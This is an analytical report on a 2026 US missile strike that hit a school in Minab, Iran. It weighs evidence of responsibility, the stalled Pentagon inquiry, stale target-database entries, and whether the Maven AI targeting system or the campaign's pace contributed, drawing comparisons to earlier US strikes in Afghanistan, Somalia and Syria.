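The evidence points overwhelmingly to the United States. On 4 March Caine showed reporters on a map that American forces had been attacking along Iran's southern side, where Minab is, and Israeli forces in the north. Four days later the research group Bellingcat said it had authenticated a video of a Tomahawk hitting next to the school, ProPublica reported. The United States is the only country in the war known to have Tomahawks. Several people told the Washington Post that the building was on an American target list and that the military may have mistaken it for a military site, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Two of the Post's sources said intelligence had labelled it a factory or an arms depot. *Pentagon Report* (Turse, 2026) describes the cause as an American "targeting error".

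In September a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that US forces had carried out the strike and that it was a war crime. The mission also found that the school was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile.

American officials said much less. In the interview Bloomberg Law published on 5 March, Hawkins said Centcom took the reports seriously and was looking into them, and that US forces never target civilians. Hegseth had given the same answer the day before. When another reporter asked whose munition it was, he replied, "We're investigating it. Thank you." Both men denied a deliberate attack on civilians, but more likely US forces had aimed at the building without knowing what it was.

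Trump told reporters on 7 March, without giving evidence, that the strike was "done by Iran". A Bloomberg investigation reported in September that Pentagon personnel had known within hours that the US was responsible. If so, they already knew this when Hegseth declined to say who had carried out the strike.

### The warnings and the inquiry

The military opened a formal investigation in March, Michigan Public reported. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reported that investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike. Lawmakers demanded the findings on 13 July, Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. The Pentagon had still not released them in late November, O'Connor wrote. Representative Thomas Massie, a Republican who told reporters that "there's no fog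 of war on the first day," had by then cited the school in an article of impeachment against Hegseth.

Most of what outsiders know about the cause therefore comes from leaks. In July, three sources told CNN that senior commanders had disregarded warnings in the database that intelligence on targets in Iran was very old, according to Anadolu Ajansı. Intelligence and military officials had also exchanged messages about re-examining targets that relied on years-old evidence. The Jerusalem Post, also citing CNN, reported that the military had delayed an intelligence review connected to the strike.

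These reports change the nature of the mistake, because a commander who attacks despite a warning that the record is old has accepted a risk to whoever is in the building, rather than unknowingly relied on bad data. However, the warnings seem to have covered many targets, and it isn't clear whether any commander saw one about this site.

Oona Hathaway, a law professor at Yale, has said that an honest mistake would not necessarily be a war crime, but that relying on old data might be one if it reflected "a reckless lack of care".

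### Was AI to blame?

There are two accounts of AI's role. The first is that the military relied on it too much. The unreleased Pentagon review reached this conclusion and also found gaps in the information about the site. O'Connor mentions similar reports, and Klare notes that critics of the war drew the same conclusion from the damage to civilian buildings.

In the second account, people failed to keep the target list up to date. Semafor reported in March that the compound probably came from a list that Centcom had built up over decades, and that analysts had overlooked the new walls and separate entrance in satellite images. They had also missed public information about the school, or had not added it to the database. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings. Semafor's sources thought AI would probably not have made this error, because it can compare far more images and documents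 than people can.

The second account explains the source of the error more convincingly. The entry was older than Maven, and evidence that it was wrong had been available for years. But Semafor's description of the final checks mostly covers normal practice. Human reviewers would normally recheck targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, and could ask for image-recognition software to compare old and new pictures of anything suspicious. Nobody has said whether they did so for Minab.

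The two accounts may also be compatible, because "over-reliance" could mean several things. Staff might have trusted a target because software ranked it highly, or assumed that software would catch old entries. Or the department might have cut human reviewers in the belief that AI could replace them. In that last case, both accounts would be true, because people would have failed to maintain the list partly because there were too few of them.

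Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, groups Minab with two earlier American errors. In Afghanistan, a strike on a medical facility killed at least 42 people in October 2015, and a strike in August 2021 killed 10 civilians, seven of them children, after US forces misidentified them. The 2015 strike is the more useful comparison because it happened before Maven existed. It shows that the American military can hit a protected building without Maven, but it does not rule out that Maven had an effect in 2026.

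Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that it is too narrow to ask only whether an AI system mistook the school for a military site. Even if AI did not create the faulty intelligence, the article argues, it can amplify existing failures by changing the conditions in which officers and lawyers exercise judgement. This is plausible, but to test it for Minab, investigators would need to know what Maven displayed about the site, including whether it showed the age of the record.

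### Three possible faults

The argument about AI is easier to settle if we separate the three things that could have gone wrong.

| Possible fault | Evidence for it | Could tempo have made it worse? | Could AI have made it worse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong entry in the database | The school had been walled off from the compound for at least nine years | No | Only by making an old record look better supported |
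| No recheck before the strike | Reports of disregarded warnings and a delayed review | Yes, because so many targets needed one at once | Yes, if staff assumed software had done it |
| Too little time | A reported late request for an overwhelming attack | Yes | Indirectly, if it encouraged commanders to set short deadlines |

The entry was almost certainly wrong, and neither the pace of the campaign nor AI caused the error. Analysts had at least nine years between the wall's appearance and the strike to correct the record, and one noticed the changes in 2019. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which runs both the old target database and its long-delayed replacement, did not directly address the system's flaws when Bloomberg asked, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

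Tempo and AI are most likely to have contributed through the failure to recheck. Rechecking 1,000 targets takes far longer than rechecking 50, and the department had been cutting the staff who specialised in this. AI could have helped by doing the first comparison automatically, but it could also have done harm if a polished entry on a screen made officers think someone had checked it recently.

The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want software to compare every target with public services such as Google Maps and flag anomalies for a person to review. This might well have flagged the school. But if CNN's sources are right, the military already had warnings about old intelligence and commanders disregarded them. An automatic flag would have saved the children only if someone had been obliged to act on it.

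Lack of time, at least in its usual form, is the weakest of the three explanations because the school was a fixed building. Bloomberg's investigation does report that Trump asked for an overwhelming attack in the last days of February, which shortened the time for compiling targets. The rush could not have created the school's entry, which was more than ten years old, but it could have kept analysts busy with new targets when they should have been rechecking old ones.

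The pace also affected when the missile arrived. Strikes on the compound began about an hour and a half after the first strikes on Iran, during a school day. If Centcom had left this site until after dark, the same wrong entry would probably have led to the destruction of an empty school. Commanders had reasons to hit many targets at once, such as surprise, but it is less clear why this compound had to be among the first. Forensic Architecture thought the compound's work was probably administrative, and Minab's mayor said it had been closed for about 15 years. Striking so much so early could therefore have led to deaths even if every target had received unlimited time for review.

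### Finding out afterwards

A slower campaign also lets a force learn from its first mistake. In an invented example, 10 of the 1,000 entries on a target list are schools or clinics, and nobody knows which. A force that attacks 20 targets a day in random order should expect to hit the first of the 10 on about the fifth day. If it then stops and rechecks the rest of the list, it can avoid the other nine. A force that attacks all 1,000 on the first day will hit all 10 before anyone has finished investigating the first.

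This works only if someone investigates and the results reach the people choosing targets. Lewis, the former adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries that don't assess the effects of operations involving AI can't say whether their tools "are making things better or worse". Minab closely fits his warning about unchallenged assumptions. For years, people who used the database assumed that a building was still military because it once had been.

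Outsiders have attempted some of this assessment. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), published by Airwars in November 2026, examines Somalia, one of the first places where the US military used Maven. The software arrived in December 2017 at Baledogle, an airbase that housed American special forces. Its developers had trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that the country was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American wars of the time, such as Iraq and Afghanistan. Shabibi found that civilian harm increased with the introduction of AI and found no evidence that AI had reduced it.

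The second finding is more reliable than the first. The study starts from when Maven arrived, and other things changed in Somalia around the same time. In March 2017, for example, Trump had loosened the rules for American strikes in parts of the country, which could have raised civilian deaths without any new software. A better test would compare strikes that used Maven with strikes that did not, but the number of strikes that Maven aided remains classified. Reports of deaths in insurgent-held areas are also hard to verify.

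Somalia is an imperfect guide to Iran. Maven's early models searched drone video, so the study is more relevant to mobile targets than to buildings on an old target list, and the models have probably improved since. Still, the study weakens any assumption that adding AI to targeting makes it safer for civilians, because a large safety benefit should have been visible in Somalia.

Shabibi also describes a case in which the software's contribution is unusually clear. During the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria in October 2019, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed near the compound, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The attack killed two men, and their friend Barakat lost his right arm. Barakat told NPR that the three were on their way home from work at an olive press.

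This was nearly the reverse of what happened in Minab. The software correctly detected a vehicle that people had overlooked, but the people who acted on the detection had little time to find out who was inside. Faster and more accurate detection would not have prevented the attack. The US military rejected Barakat's claim of civilian harm, then opened a second review after an NPR investigation but never released the results.
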